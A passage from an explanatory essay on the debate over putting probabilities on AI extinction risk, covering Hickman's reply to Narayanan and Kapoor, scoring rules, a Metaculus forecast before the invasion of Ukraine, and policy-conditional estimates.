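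They also thought that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of their range. For example, a forecaster who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 should report the average, about 1 in 200. That is nearer the higher figure in ratio terms, but it isn't exaggerated, because it is the forecaster's actual probability for the event and the one to use in weighing costs against benefits.

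### Replies

In August 2024 Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024) that numbers help people find out what they disagree about. She imagined one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 per cent, and considered how each would view a cyberattack, carried out with AI, that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1 per cent chance, and would raise their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second thinks it has an 80 per cent chance, and would raise theirs only to 10.2 per cent. They therefore disagree about something that events could settle.

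However, the first person's numbers cannot all be right. A 1 per cent chance of an event that would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the starting figure. This error helps Hickman's case, because anyone can find it by multiplying two numbers, but nobody could have found it if the person had called the attack "unlikely" and the risk "remote". Consistent numbers can still be wrong, though, so the example supports stating probabilities but doesn't show that they are accurate.

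Hickman also described Metaculus forecasts from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The forecasters' combined probability of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34 per cent on 15 December 2021 to 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, two weeks after Al Jazeera had published an article saying that it would not. One success picked afterwards is weak evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting works for geopolitics. The example better supports Hickman's claim that changes in a forecast are informative even when people doubt its exact level.

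She suggested that people who are repeatedly surprised by progress in AI deserve less trust when they dismiss its dangers. The tournament's results partly fit this, since the superforecasters gave lower estimates of extinction than the AI experts and were more surprised by AI's progress. But the comparison covers only two groups and four results, all of which went the same way. People can also predict fast progress correctly and be wrong about whether anyone will lose control of the technology.

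Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predicted that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asked by how much. A reader who commented on the essay argued that if the risk is so hard to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. This objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay, but by their own standard it needs a basis that a doubter would accept.

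Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how a policy would change the risk, and that a single probability of extinction does not show this. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Hickman acknowledged that forecasts of AI risk also depend on whether governments intervene. One forecaster might therefore say 1 per cent and another 10 per cent only because the first expects strict regulation. An elicitation could remove this ambiguity by asking for two probabilities, one with a particular policy and one without it.
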